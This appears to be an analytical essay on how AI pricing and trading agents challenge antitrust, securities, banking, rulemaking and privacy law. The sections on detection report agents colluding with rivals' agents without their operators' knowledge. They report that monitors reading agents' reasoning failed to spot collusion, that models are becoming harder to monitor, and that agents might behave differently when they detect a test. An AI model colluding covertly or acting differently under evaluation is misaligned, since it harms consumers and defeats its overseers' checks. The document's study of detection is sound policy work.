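### When no person knows

Leniency programmes depend on someone having something to confess. A manager who told an agent to maximise profit, and never learned that it was coordinating with a rival's agent, has nothing to report. As a rough illustration, suppose authorities catch 15% of cartels each year and two-thirds of those cases come from confessions. Without confessions, the rate would fall to 5%, and the penalty needed to deter a cartel would triple. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because authorities would have discovered some of these cartels anyway.

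Confessions might still happen if the agents exchanged messages. Each company would then have a copy of the evidence, and the first to find it in its records and confess could win immunity. Idowu and colleagues propose rewarding agents that report collusion, or adding agents solely to look for it. But an agent faces no fine and gains nothing from immunity unless its operator builds in such incentives. A company that profits from the collusion has little reason to do that, so the job falls to marketplaces and other platforms that host many companies' agents.

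Messages like those in Anthropic's experiment, where agents agreed on minimum prices, could be better evidence than most cartels leave. If agents coordinate only by watching each other's prices, investigators would find little beyond the price data and the agents' instructions, which may not mention collusion.

Complaints and screens are less affected because they rely on prices, not on anyone's knowledge. However, a screen designed around human cartels may miss collusion by agents. Sudden joint price rises are a familiar warning sign, but the most collusive agents in Lee's study started with high prices and then cut them, which could look like competition to an outsider.

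Authorities would also have to decide whom to punish. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can slightly modify a banned agent and release it as a new one at almost no cost. They also warn that it may be unfair to punish a company for behaviour it did not program. But penalties on a particular agent are easy to evade, so authorities would have to penalise the company that profits from it, even if nobody there intended to collude.

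### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text could replace some of the lost evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls it a unique but imperfect and fragile opportunity to spot an AI system's intent to misbehave. An investigator might be able to read why an agent raised its price, whereas a human manager might never have written down their reasons.

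Riemer and colleagues tested whether another AI model could detect collusion by reading their pricing agents' reasoning. They adjusted the agents so that some priced almost competitively and others colluded heavily, with profit gains ranging from 0.013 to 0.781. The model's average estimate of the probability of collusion stayed between 32% and 34% across this range. Seven different AI judges did no better, whether they gave a probability or a score from 1 to 10.

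Evidence that looks the same whether or not an agent is colluding has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not change an investigator's mind. Riemer and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning was never a reliable record of how the agents chose their prices. They do not think the agents were hiding anything.

The researchers deliberately altered a small model, so their result shows that reading the reasoning can fail, but not how often it fails with ordinary agents. The text also changed noticeably when the agents had explicit instructions to collude. Reading it might therefore help to catch a company that gave such instructions, though the instructions themselves would be better evidence.

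In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported that several of the properties that make these models possible to monitor are weakening. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these changes came faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. None of this research was about pricing, but the evidence a competition authority could get from reading agents' reasoning is likely to get worse.

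### Testing the agent instead

Investigators can copy an AI agent and run it again, which they cannot do with a human pricing manager. If the company has kept the agent's model, instructions and data, they can change what a rival did and see whether the agent would have charged a different price.

Such a test could distinguish collusion from a shared rise in costs, which is often impossible with price data alone. Investigators could hold costs fixed and tell the agent that only today's profit matters. If the agent then drops its price to the competitive level, as Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek agents did, costs cannot explain why the price had been higher. Investigators could also have a simulated rival cut its price and see whether the agent punishes it.

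Repeating the test makes the estimate more precise. Riemer and colleagues ran their basic experiment 20 times and measured a profit gain of 0.44, give or take 0.14. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 500 runs would reduce it to about 0.03. With two agents and 300 rounds per run, that would take 300,000 pricing decisions. Lee's Claude agents cost a twentieth of a cent per decision, which would bring the total to about $150, though a model that reasons at length would cost more.

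The experiment that discredited the agents' reasoning also supports this approach. The AI judges could not tell the competitive agents from the collusive ones by reading that reasoning, but the two groups had clearly different prices and profits.

Software may also record a purpose that a manager would have kept private. *A General Framework for Analyzing the Effects of Algorithms* (Gal and Padilla, 2024) describes an FTC complaint about an Amazon algorithm that predicted which rival shops would follow if Amazon raised its prices. The FTC alleges that the algorithm earned Amazon more than $1 billion in excess profit. If managers had made the same predictions in their heads, investigators would have much more trouble proving it.

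Testing one company's agent may not be enough, however. In Lee's study, the same model colluded with some rivals and competed with others, so a company that tests only its own agent could honestly find nothing wrong, and investigators would need the rivals' software too. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

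An agent may also behave differently when it detects a test. Riemer and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed emissions tests and then polluted more on the road. They expect neither an agent's answers nor its written reasoning would reliably reveal that it had recognised the test. Investigators can compare the test results with the prices the agent charged, which would expose a large difference but might not explain it.

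Even a perfect test would show only how an agent behaves. Keeping prices high by watching rivals, without an agreement, is usually lawful. Whether agents should have to pass such tests before companies use them is a separate question.

### What the agents replace

Whether delegation makes coordination harder to detect depends on how people would have coordinated without agents. The petrol retailers in Quebec coordinated by telephone, and investigators caught them by wiretapping their calls. If agents had let those retailers reach the same prices without talking, the wiretaps would have recorded nothing. Agents reduce the chance of detection most when they turn an explicit cartel into tacit collusion.

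The Melbourne petrol retailers that David Byrne studied raised their margins without calling each other. Investigators could study their prices but could not rerun the decisions behind them. If AI agents had set those prices, and the retailers had kept the software, investigators could have tested whether the agents were holding prices high because they expected rivals to respond. Delegating pricing to agents can therefore make tacit collusion easier to detect than it was among people.

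When agents agree on prices in messages, the chance of catching them depends on whether anyone keeps and reads those messages. Suppose the loss of confessions has cut the yearly detection rate from 15% to 5%. If authorities examined the agents' messages in one market in eight each year, and recognised an agreement four times out of five, they would catch 10% of these cartels a year, almost making up for the lost confessions. But this would work only if the messages still existed, and a company that profits from high prices has a reason to delete them early.

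## Other antitrust tolerances that assume human limits

Matching a rival's price is not the only conduct that competition law leaves alone partly because people do it badly. Companies may usually swap old sales data with competitors, sell below cost for a while, buy the same pricing software as the firm next door, or merge if enough other firms remain. Gal and Padilla sort rules like these by how they should change once companies use algorithms:

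| What algorithms call for | Examples |
|---|---|
| A stricter rule | Exchanges of old data, predatory pricing, shared pricing software |
| No change | Proof of market power |
| The same rule, applied more often | Joint dominance in the European Union |
| A laxer rule | Blocking mergers that harm any one group of customers |
| A new prohibition | Tacit collusion between pricing programs |
| New indicators | The market-share thresholds for mergers |

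They would tighten a rule when algorithms make the harmful explanation of some conduct more plausible or make false positives relatively less damaging, and loosen it in the opposite case. Their support is mostly theoretical, and they assume that every firm in a market can get good algorithms. The evidence is much better for some rows of the table than for others.

### Mergers

Authorities worry about mergers partly because coordination is easier among fewer firms. In the United States they measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. Suppose six petrol chains have 25%, 20%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 10% of a city's sales. The index is 625 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 100, or 1,850. If the two smallest chains merge, their joint share of 20% adds 400 instead of 200, and the index rises to 2,050.

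Under the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *2023 Merger Guidelines* (2023), the agencies presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The petrol merger meets both conditions, but it would have escaped the presumption under the previous guidelines, which set the levels at 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The agencies also presume harm if the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100. Companies can rebut these presumptions, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

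The Trump administration kept the guidelines. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's explanation that guidelines "work best when there's some stability". *M&A Review in the AI Era* (The App Association, 2026) lists the guidelines among the Biden-era policies that survived the transition.

For firms of equal size, the thresholds translate into a number of sellers:

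| Equal firms before and after the merger | Index after the merger | Presumed illegal under 2010 levels | Presumed illegal now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 2,800 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 to 5 | 2,222 | No | Yes |
| 7 to 6 | 1,837 | No | Yes |
| 8 to 7 | 1,563 | No | No |

Some of Lee's four-seller markets colluded heavily, while Keppo and colleagues' five agents never settled on a price. The current American thresholds therefore cover every group size in which those experiments found stable collusion, with some margin. This coverage is partly luck, because the agencies were returning to the levels they had used from 1982 to 2010, not responding to software.

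The case for change is stronger where authorities assume that fewer firms are enough to make coordination unlikely. Gal and Padilla read the United Kingdom's 2010 merger guidelines as assuming that coordination is unlikely with more than three firms. The OECD has suggested examining mergers that reduce the number of firms from five to four, and the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke would look at markets with five or six significant firms.

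A better threshold might also depend on factors the index leaves out. Gal and Padilla cite Michael Coutts's proposal to consider how visible prices are and how often firms sell. Pricing agents have shown little advantage over people when rivals negotiate secret discounts, so lowering the threshold for every market would add false positives where there is no new danger.

The index also doesn't account for which software each firm uses. If a firm with 12% of the market buys one with 4%, the index rises by only 96, too little to trigger the presumption, but the smaller firm might be running the one program that keeps undercutting everyone else. In Lee's experiment, a single model prevented most of the markets it was in from settling. All the sellers in that experiment were the same size, though, and a firm with 4% of sales might have less influence.

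Gal and Padilla find a similar problem in how the guidelines treat monitoring. If two merging firms track and respond to each other's prices, the agencies may take this as evidence that they compete. But the same behavior could also be how their software keeps prices high. An authority that mistook this coordination for competition would look for lost competition between the two firms, when the greater danger might be that the merger makes their coordination with other firms more stable.

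### Old data

Rivals that tell each other their future prices risk a price-fixing case, but those that exchange last year's figures usually do not, because regulators doubt that old figures have much effect on today's prices. Hovenkamp points out that reliable information can also make markets work better. American courts therefore judge most exchanges under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits and harms of each one.

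Gal and Padilla argue that software can find patterns in old data that people would miss, and can use them to predict how a rival's pricing program will respond. Suppose the two petrol stations each earn $400 a day, and one is considering cutting its price by 10 cents. If the other station does not match the cut, the first will sell 1,500 gallons at a margin of 30 cents and earn $450. If the other does match it, the first will earn $300. The cut is worthwhile only if the chance of a match is below one third. An owner who guesses that the chance is 20% will cut the price, but one whose software has found that the other station matched 95% of last year's cuts will leave it unchanged.

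Old data are useful here only if the rival still makes decisions the same way. A new manager may have different habits, but a program that nobody has changed will respond as it did last year. *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) lists this kind of long-term commitment among the features that distinguish pricing systems from human strategies. Agents that run on language models may be less predictable than simple programs, since a company can switch models at any time.

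The same data can also encourage competition. If they show that the other station took two weeks to match a price cut, the first owner has a good reason to cut prices. Experiments suggest that price data help collusion on balance, since Keppo and colleagues' agents raised prices less when one could not see the other's past prices. But those agents normally saw prices from the latest rounds, which are a better guide to a rival's plans than year-old records are.

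Gal and Padilla would review some exchanges of data more quickly and sceptically, or require the companies to show that the exchanges are harmless. This seems reasonable for records detailed enough to reveal how each firm responds to its rivals. It seems much less reasonable for an industry's annual averages, because no program could learn from them how a particular firm reacts. The level of detail may therefore be a better test than the age of the data.

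American policy on the subject is unsettled. The antitrust agencies withdrew their long-standing guidance on cooperation between competitors at the end of the Biden administration. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on a replacement, including on information sharing and algorithmic pricing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). That July the Justice Department reached a settlement with the property manager Willow Bridge that, in Hovenkamp's account, goes beyond price-fixing by restricting exchanges of pricing information between landlords.

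### Predatory pricing

*Brooke Group*, the 1993 cigarette case, requires a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing to prove that the defendant sold below cost and had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses. The recoupment requirement reflects a belief that predation is usually irrational, because a large firm must lose money on every customer to drive out a small rival.

Software that sets a separate price for each customer can make predation much cheaper. Suppose a company charges each of its 100,000 customers $12 a month and spends $10 a month to supply each one. A new competitor appeals mainly to 10,000 of them. If the company cuts its price to $9 for everyone, it gives up $300,000 a month. If its software identifies those 10,000 customers and offers the $9 price only to them, the company gives up $30,000 a month.

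After a year, the competitor closes and the company raises everyone's price by 50 cents, which brings in an extra $50,000 a month. At that rate, it would need six years to recoup the cost of the general price cut, but only about seven months for the targeted one.

The targeted cut is also harder to recognise, because the company's average price during that year is $11.70, well above its cost. A court that looked at total sales would see no predation. Gal and Padilla support the law professor Christopher Leslie's proposal to compare price with cost only on the sales made below cost. They also want courts to stop requiring proof of recoupment. The other 90,000 customers never get the low price and lose the savings that a lasting competitor might have brought, so they are worse off even if the company never recoups its losses.

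The argument for examining the targeted sales separately is stronger than the argument for abandoning the recoupment test. If software makes recoupment quick and likely, plaintiffs should find it easier to prove. The test would still protect a company whose discounts could not plausibly lead to a monopoly. That protection matters because companies also compete normally by offering better prices to customers who are about to leave. The new competitor may be able to target discounts too, especially if algorithms are as widely available as Gal and Padilla assume.

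AI agents weaken one argument in *Brooke Group*, that a predator is unlikely to recoup its losses through tacit collusion because such collusion is so difficult. But this affects only predators that need their rivals' cooperation. The evidence that software makes predation cheaper for a single firm is still theoretical.

### When rivals buy the same software

Companies have long been free to hire the same consultant as a competitor. The law can tolerate this if each manager weighs the advice and then sets a price independently, but software can advise every competitor daily and carry out its advice without anyone reading it.

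*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025) is an appeals court decision on a case of this kind. Guests had sued five hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed GuestRev, a program that recommended room prices at least once a day. Hotels could set it to "autopilot" to upload its recommended prices automatically. Cendyn, which sold the program, advertised that customers accepted 90% of the recommendations. A related tool collected competitors' public prices and supplied them to GuestRev.

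The hotels also gave Cendyn private data about their prices and occupancy. But the guests did not claim that Cendyn pooled these data or used one hotel's data to advise another, and the licences did not require any hotel to follow the recommendations.

The guests originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its advice. Bea wrote that such an agreement to follow the advice would "undoubtedly" be illegal, but the trial court found too few facts to suggest one, and the guests dropped this claim on appeal. They still claimed that the separate licences, taken together, had raised prices. The appeals court rejected this because nothing in the licences or in how they worked limited any hotel's ability or incentive to compete. A price rise after several competitors buy the same service does not by itself show that the contracts restrained trade.

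The full appeals court refused to rehear the case in December 2025 (Law360, *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*), and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2026 (Sethi).

Hovenkamp thinks the decision was wrong, and contrasts it with the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommended rents to large landlords. The plaintiffs in that litigation alleged that the landlords agreed to charge rents based on their competitors' private data. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects to requiring a causal link between the licences and a restraint on competition. Gal and Padilla had already criticised an earlier ruling by the trial judge in the hotel case, who relied partly on the hotels' freedom to reject the recommendations. They argue that rivals can coordinate without being obliged to follow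 recommendations if each knows that the others are getting similar advice and that following it is profitable.

That is a good criticism of any rule that protects software merely because its users may ignore it. But the guests had a weak case on the facts. The hotels adopted the software over about ten years, beginning with Caesars in 2004, which is hard to reconcile with a joint plan. The court dismissed the lawsuit before trial, so nobody has established whether GuestRev raised prices. The 90% figure comes from advertising.

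Staggered adoption could help answer that question. Sethi suggests testing whether subscribers' average price rises as more competitors subscribe. If GuestRev only helped each hotel predict demand, Caesars should have gained most when it adopted the program itself. If Caesars's prices rose again whenever another hotel joined, and similar hotels elsewhere did not raise theirs at the same time, that would suggest coordination. Courts could apply such a test without banning shared software, but only if they let a case proceed far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain the data.

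### Predicting who will follow

A company that raises its price alone risks losing customers, which limits how often human managers try it. The FTC alleges that Amazon reduced this risk with a prediction algorithm code-named Project Nessie. According to PYMNTS, the agency described it as a "secret algorithm" that picked out specific products.

An invented example shows why choosing the right products matters. Suppose raising a product's price earns a shop an extra $900 a week if rivals follow and loses it $1,500 if they don't. If rivals follow on half of all products, raising every price would lose an average of $300 per product a week. If a program picks out half of the products, and rivals follow on 80% of those, raising only those prices would gain an average of $420 per product a week. The program does not have to communicate with the rivals or change how they behave.

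No agreement is involved, so the main American law against price-fixing does not apply. In September 2024 a federal judge allowed the FTC's claim about Project Nessie to continue, but treated the conduct as the act of a single company. According to Sethi, the FTC can therefore challenge the conduct only under its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition, and must show that Amazon had an anticompetitive purpose. Law360 reported that in March 2025 the judge permanently dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's state-law claims about the same project.

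The FTC's claim has not yet gone to trial. The FTC and Amazon filed their final pretrial answers on November 25, 2026, and Judge John Chun is due to hear the wider case without a jury from March 29, 2027. Pretrial motions may still narrow the claims, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether the trial should start in March. Most of the case concerns Amazon's rules for sellers, which the FTC and the states suing with it say cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust.

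Because purpose must be proved, managers' messages are important even when software chose the prices. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* records that in February 2026 the FTC accused Amazon executives of using auto-deleting chats to hide evidence about the seller rules, and that Amazon denies the accusation.

Project Nessie is a candidate for Gal and Padilla's category of new prohibitions, because the existing ban requires an agreement and this kind of software can raise prices without one. A rule against predicting rivals' reactions would go too far, since every sensible seller considers them. The FTC alleges something narrower, a program that raises prices specifically where it expects competitors to follow. If the agency proves the extra profits it alleges, the case will provide better evidence of harm than any simulated market. But a judgment based on Amazon's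 purpose might not apply to a company whose agent learned the same strategy by itself.

### A European rule already available

European Union law offers one way around the need for an agreement. It forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, which several independent companies can hold jointly. In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice held that joint dominance does not require an agreement or shared ownership. The economic links in a market with few sellers may be enough.

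In *Airtours*, a later merger case, the court set out three things an authority must show. Each firm must be able to see whether the others are keeping to the common policy. Firms must have a reason not to depart from it, such as the threat of retaliation. Customers and other competitors must be unable to undo the result, for instance by switching to a new supplier.

Gal and Padilla argue that algorithms, which can monitor rivals and respond quickly to a price cut, make the first two conditions easier to meet. They want authorities to use the rule more often. The European Commission has rarely used it and, by their account, has brought no further abuse cases under it since *Airtours*.

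The experiments support them on monitoring but much less on retaliation, because Lee's most collusive agents seldom punished undercutting. An authority that required proof of retaliation would miss this kind of collusion.

Proving joint dominance is also not enough, because holding a dominant position is legal. The authority must then show an abuse, and if the firms have only kept prices high, the obvious abuse to allege is unfairly high pricing. A court would have to decide how high is too high, which again raises Donald Turner's question of what it should order the firms to do. The rule is therefore most useful where an authority can identify a practice that the firms could stop.

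A separate rule, on "facilitating practices", already targets such steps. Gal and Padilla give the example of a company that lets competitors read its pricing algorithm, with no benefit to customers. Competitors could then see in advance how it would respond to a price cut. The Justice Department acted against the airlines' advance fare announcements without having to judge the fares themselves, and authorities could treat this disclosure in much the same way.

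### Where the law should stay put or loosen

Many rules need no adjustment. Before punishing a company for abusing its market power, an authority has to prove that the company has such power, for example by showing that competitors could not easily enter the market or expand. An algorithm may give a company market power by greatly reducing its storage and delivery costs. In Gal and Padilla's view, the same analysis works for this advantage as for one that comes from a better factory.

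Algorithms may have made one merger rule too strict. In many countries, authorities block a merger if it would harm customers in any one market, even if customers elsewhere would gain more. When companies could not tell their customers apart, one market might include everybody who bought a product. Algorithms can now separate customers into much smaller groups, and each may count as a market, so authorities could block a merger that harms one small group even if it benefits customers overall.

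Terrell McSweeny and Brian O'Dea, whose work Gal and Padilla discuss, imagine six firms with physical shops, three of which also sell online. Two of those three want to merge. For most customers, the number of sellers would fall from six to five. But customers without a car depend on online shops, so their choice would fall from three sellers to two. If software can identify these customers, the merged firm can charge them more without losing other customers.

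Suppose the merger would cut costs enough to save 950 customers $2 each, but 50 customers without cars would pay $10 more. The gains would total $1,900 and the losses $500, yet the existing rule would block the merger. McSweeny and O'Dea would let authorities approve a merger when its overall benefits clearly outweigh a harm they cannot otherwise prevent. Gal and Padilla support exploring this approach, partly because examining hundreds of tiny markets would be expensive.

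The savings are only a forecast, though, made by companies that want the merger approved. The authority could instead approve the merger on condition that the merged firm keeps the online price close to what other customers pay. That would protect the 50 customers as well as the 950, but the authority would have to keep checking the prices the firm's software offers each group.

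## Tolerances outside antitrust

In fields other than antitrust, lawmakers also leave alone conduct that used to take effort. An American bank does not have to report a $9,000 cash deposit merely because of its size. Four investors who each own 4% of a company and are not acting together do not have to file the disclosure required of a single owner of 16%. Federal agencies accept comments without checking the commenters' identities. For most of the twentieth century, American police could follow a car on public roads for as long as they could pay officers to do it.

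Each of these tolerances does more harm if coordinating or searching becomes easier. The privacy cases are the only ones in which judges said they were relying on the difficulty. In the other three areas, that reliance is mostly an inference, and the evidence that AI agents have changed anything is uneven.

### Cash reports and payment splitting

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The reports began under a 1970 law. In 1986 Congress made it a separate crime to split a transaction into smaller ones to avoid a report. The crime carries up to five years in prison, even if the money came from a legal source.

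Splitting a payment to avoid a reporting threshold used to take some effort. In the 1980s a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino explained that it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the purpose was to avoid a report.

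The stated reason for the $10,000 threshold was the size of the transactions, not the difficulty of splitting them. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that the Supreme Court accepted the threshold only because it considered such transactions "abnormally large" in the 1970s. Adjusted for inflation, that $10,000 would be more than $80,000 today, so the tolerance has shrunk without a vote.

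Splitting takes more work when the threshold is lower. Someone with $1 million in cash who keeps each deposit 10% below the limit needs 112 deposits at the present threshold. They would need 14 if Congress raised it to $80,000, and 1,112 if Congress lowered it to $1,000.

American officials have moved towards both higher and lower reporting thresholds. In June 2026, members of Congress wrote to FinCEN asking for higher thresholds and more AI-driven monitoring. They estimated that banks and other financial firms spend $59 billion a year complying with the law as a whole (Orrick, 2026). The following month, FinCEN's director said the Treasury may act on the thresholds (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Meanwhile, between March and September 2026, some money-transfer businesses near the Mexican border had to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (PolicyRisk,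 *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch*). An earlier order had set the threshold at $200 (PolicyRisk, *Border Bucks Beware*).

AI agents could plan the 112 deposits, vary the amounts and choose the branches, but people still have to carry the cash. An agent might recruit couriers online, though the police could catch and question them. Banks can also use software to link deposits across branches. The case that AI agents have undermined the tolerance is therefore weak for cash.

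The offence of splitting is more vulnerable to AI agents because it depends on purpose. If a shop owner tells an agent to bank the takings with as few delays as possible, the agent may learn that deposits of $9,000 go through fastest. The deposits would look just like Ratzlaf's cheques, but the owner may never have thought about the reports.

### Share stakes and market manipulation

An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's voting shares must disclose the stake, and must do so within five business days if they may want to influence the company. If several investors act as a group in buying, holding or selling the shares, securities law treats them as one investor. Three funds that each hold 4% don't have to disclose anything under this rule unless they are working together, in which case they must disclose a joint stake of 12%.

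Congress created the disclosure rule in 1968 to warn shareholders when someone might be about to take control of their company. It added the group test to stop investors from evading the rule by pooling smaller stakes, so it plainly expected coordination. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in 2023 that a group can exist without an express agreement, since investors may agree informally or take concerted action. The test still does not cover investors who merely notice each other buying and do the same.

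The rules on market manipulation depend on a person's state of mind. One bans trading that moves a share's price for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell. The main fraud rule requires an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, as the Supreme Court held in 1976. The law requires proof of intent because the trades alone are ambiguous. A pension fund that buys a million shares also pushes up the price, and ordinary market makers cancel most of their orders, as do traders who place fake orders to mislead others. An agent that learned to cancel orders because it was profitable might have the same effect as a manipulator without anyone intending it.

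The best-known evidence on whether trading programs can coordinate comes from a 2025 working paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulated a market in which a few speculators have private information about an asset's value. The speculators were reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error like the Q-learning programs in the pricing experiments.

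Speculators in this position earn more if they all trade less. Suppose a share trades at $100, and two speculators know that it is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each buys the most profitable number of shares given what the other buys, they buy about 3,333 each, the price rises to $106.67, and each earns about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price stops at $105 and each earns $12,500. The people who sell to them receive $1.67 less per share, and the price reflects half of the speculators' information instead of two-thirds.

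Each speculator has an incentive to buy more. If one bought 3,750 shares while the other stuck to 2,500, the first would earn about $14,100 and the second about $9,400. Yet Dou and colleagues' programs learned to hold back without communicating, and earned more than they would have by competing.

They did so in two ways. In some markets, the programs traded cautiously until a large price swing, and then traded aggressively. The aggressive trading works as a punishment if a large swing usually means that someone has bought too much. Accordingly, Dou and colleagues found this pattern where there was little "noise trading" (trades unrelated to information) and where many other investors did not respond to information about the asset's value. Under other conditions, a program that lost money on an aggressive trade stopped trying such trades, even when they would have been profitable on average.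 Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, quotes Dou's explanation that everyone can profit if all the machines make this mistake together.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling this collusion, asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" This is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of the word. It also describes the legal problem quite well, since the sellers in the example lose the same $1.67 a share whether or not the buyers agreed to anything.

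A better reason for doubt is that the second mechanism depends on nobody noticing the mistake. In the example, a fund that tested larger trades could earn an extra $1,600, and real funds have strong incentives to look for such gains. The mistake is more likely to last if the funds all use similar software. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the argument that markets can be efficient even when individual traders are naive depends on the traders' errors being independent. Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office similarly worries that models trained on the same data could lead many investors to buy or sell at once.

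These simulations are more relevant to the agreement requirement than to the manipulation rule. Traders have no general duty to use everything they know, so buying fewer shares would not usually be manipulation even if a person did it deliberately. The programs also did not build up stakes in a company, so the simulations do not test the 5% threshold. According to Goldstein, regulators have looked for communication because they believed that people could not sustain price-fixing without it. The simulations cast doubt on that belief, but it comes from a researcher's account of how regulators work and does not appear in the 5% rule or the group test.

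### Comments from people who may not exist

Federal agencies in the United States must usually publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before making the rule final. They generally accept comments without checking who sent them, probably because a good argument is worth reading whoever makes it and identity checks would deter some real people. The arrangement may also have been tolerable because flooding an agency with fake comments used to take money or at least some skill, though this is an inference and not a reason Congress gave.

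In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General's office found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Broadband for America, a broadband industry group, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 49 cents per comment. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that another 7.7 million apparently came from one college student in California.

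The industry had hired firms that collect consumers' details for marketing. Three of these firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, but the Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud (Next TV, *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*). A company that delegates the work to an AI agent could be in the same position, having paid for public support without asking how the agent obtained it.

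The student's comments show that submitting in bulk was already cheap in 2017. Language models also make it cheap to vary the text. Schneier on Security (2021) argues that investigators detected the net neutrality campaign because it was relatively crude, and that AI can produce genuine-seeming comments at the same scale. Even at half a cent each, ten times what Lee's agents cost per pricing decision, 8.5 million different comments would cost about $42,500.

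As an experiment in 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model far weaker than today's to write 1,001 comments on a proposal to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments submitted, and volunteers did no better than chance at telling them from real ones. Weiss then withdrew his comments.

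The harm depends on what officials use comments for. If they only want arguments, a thousand versions of the same argument add only reading time, which AI can also reduce. If they treat the number of comments as a measure of public opinion, the 2017 figures were already useless, since about 80% of the comments were fake. AI adds a danger even for officials who look only for arguments, because an agent can invent plausible personal experiences, such as losing medical care, that an official might reasonably rely on if they were true.

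### When effort protected privacy

In 1989 the Supreme Court held in *Reporters Committee* that the FBI could withhold a man's criminal record from journalists who had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The arrests and convictions on such a record may all be public in courthouses and police stations around the country, but finding them takes a long search. The Court reasoned that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered information.

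The Court later applied similar reasoning to the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and generally requires the police to get a warrant. In *Jones* (2012), police tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, this would have required "a large team of agents, multiple vehicles, and perhaps aerial assistance". Five justices agreed that tracking someone for that long invades privacy, although the Court decided the case on the narrower ground that police had trespassed by attaching the device. In *Carpenter* (2018), a majority extended this reasoning to seven days of phone location records, and repeated Alito's remark that long surveillance had once been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken".

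Cost used to limit surveillance to the strongest cases. Suppose following a car around the clock takes five officers at a time, at $50 an hour each. Over 28 days, that comes to $168,000, which a police force would spend only if it already had good reason to suspect the driver. If a GPS device costs $200, the same budget covers 840 cars, and most of the drivers may be innocent. Requiring a warrant restores some of that limit, because the police must first show a judge that they have probable cause.

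The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three. The government argued that two hours of location data were too little to count as a search. The Court disagreed, but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

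One of the majority's reasons was that police could get around a time limit by splitting their requests. If police could take up to six hours of data freely, the Court asked, could they request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? Congress addressed the same problem in banking by making it a crime to split transactions to stay under the $10,000 threshold, whereas the Court refused to set a threshold at all. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the decision as a modest extension of *Carpenter*.

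### Restoring an earlier balance

Orin Kerr, a law professor, had already named this pattern equilibrium adjustment. When a technology makes evidence much easier or harder for the police to obtain, courts tighten or loosen the rules to restore the earlier level of police power. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) compares judges to drivers who press the accelerator uphill and ease off downhill to keep a constant speed. When cars made it easier for criminals to move evidence, courts let the police search cars without a warrant. When the police began to use thermal cameras to detect heat inside homes, the Supreme Court required a warrant.

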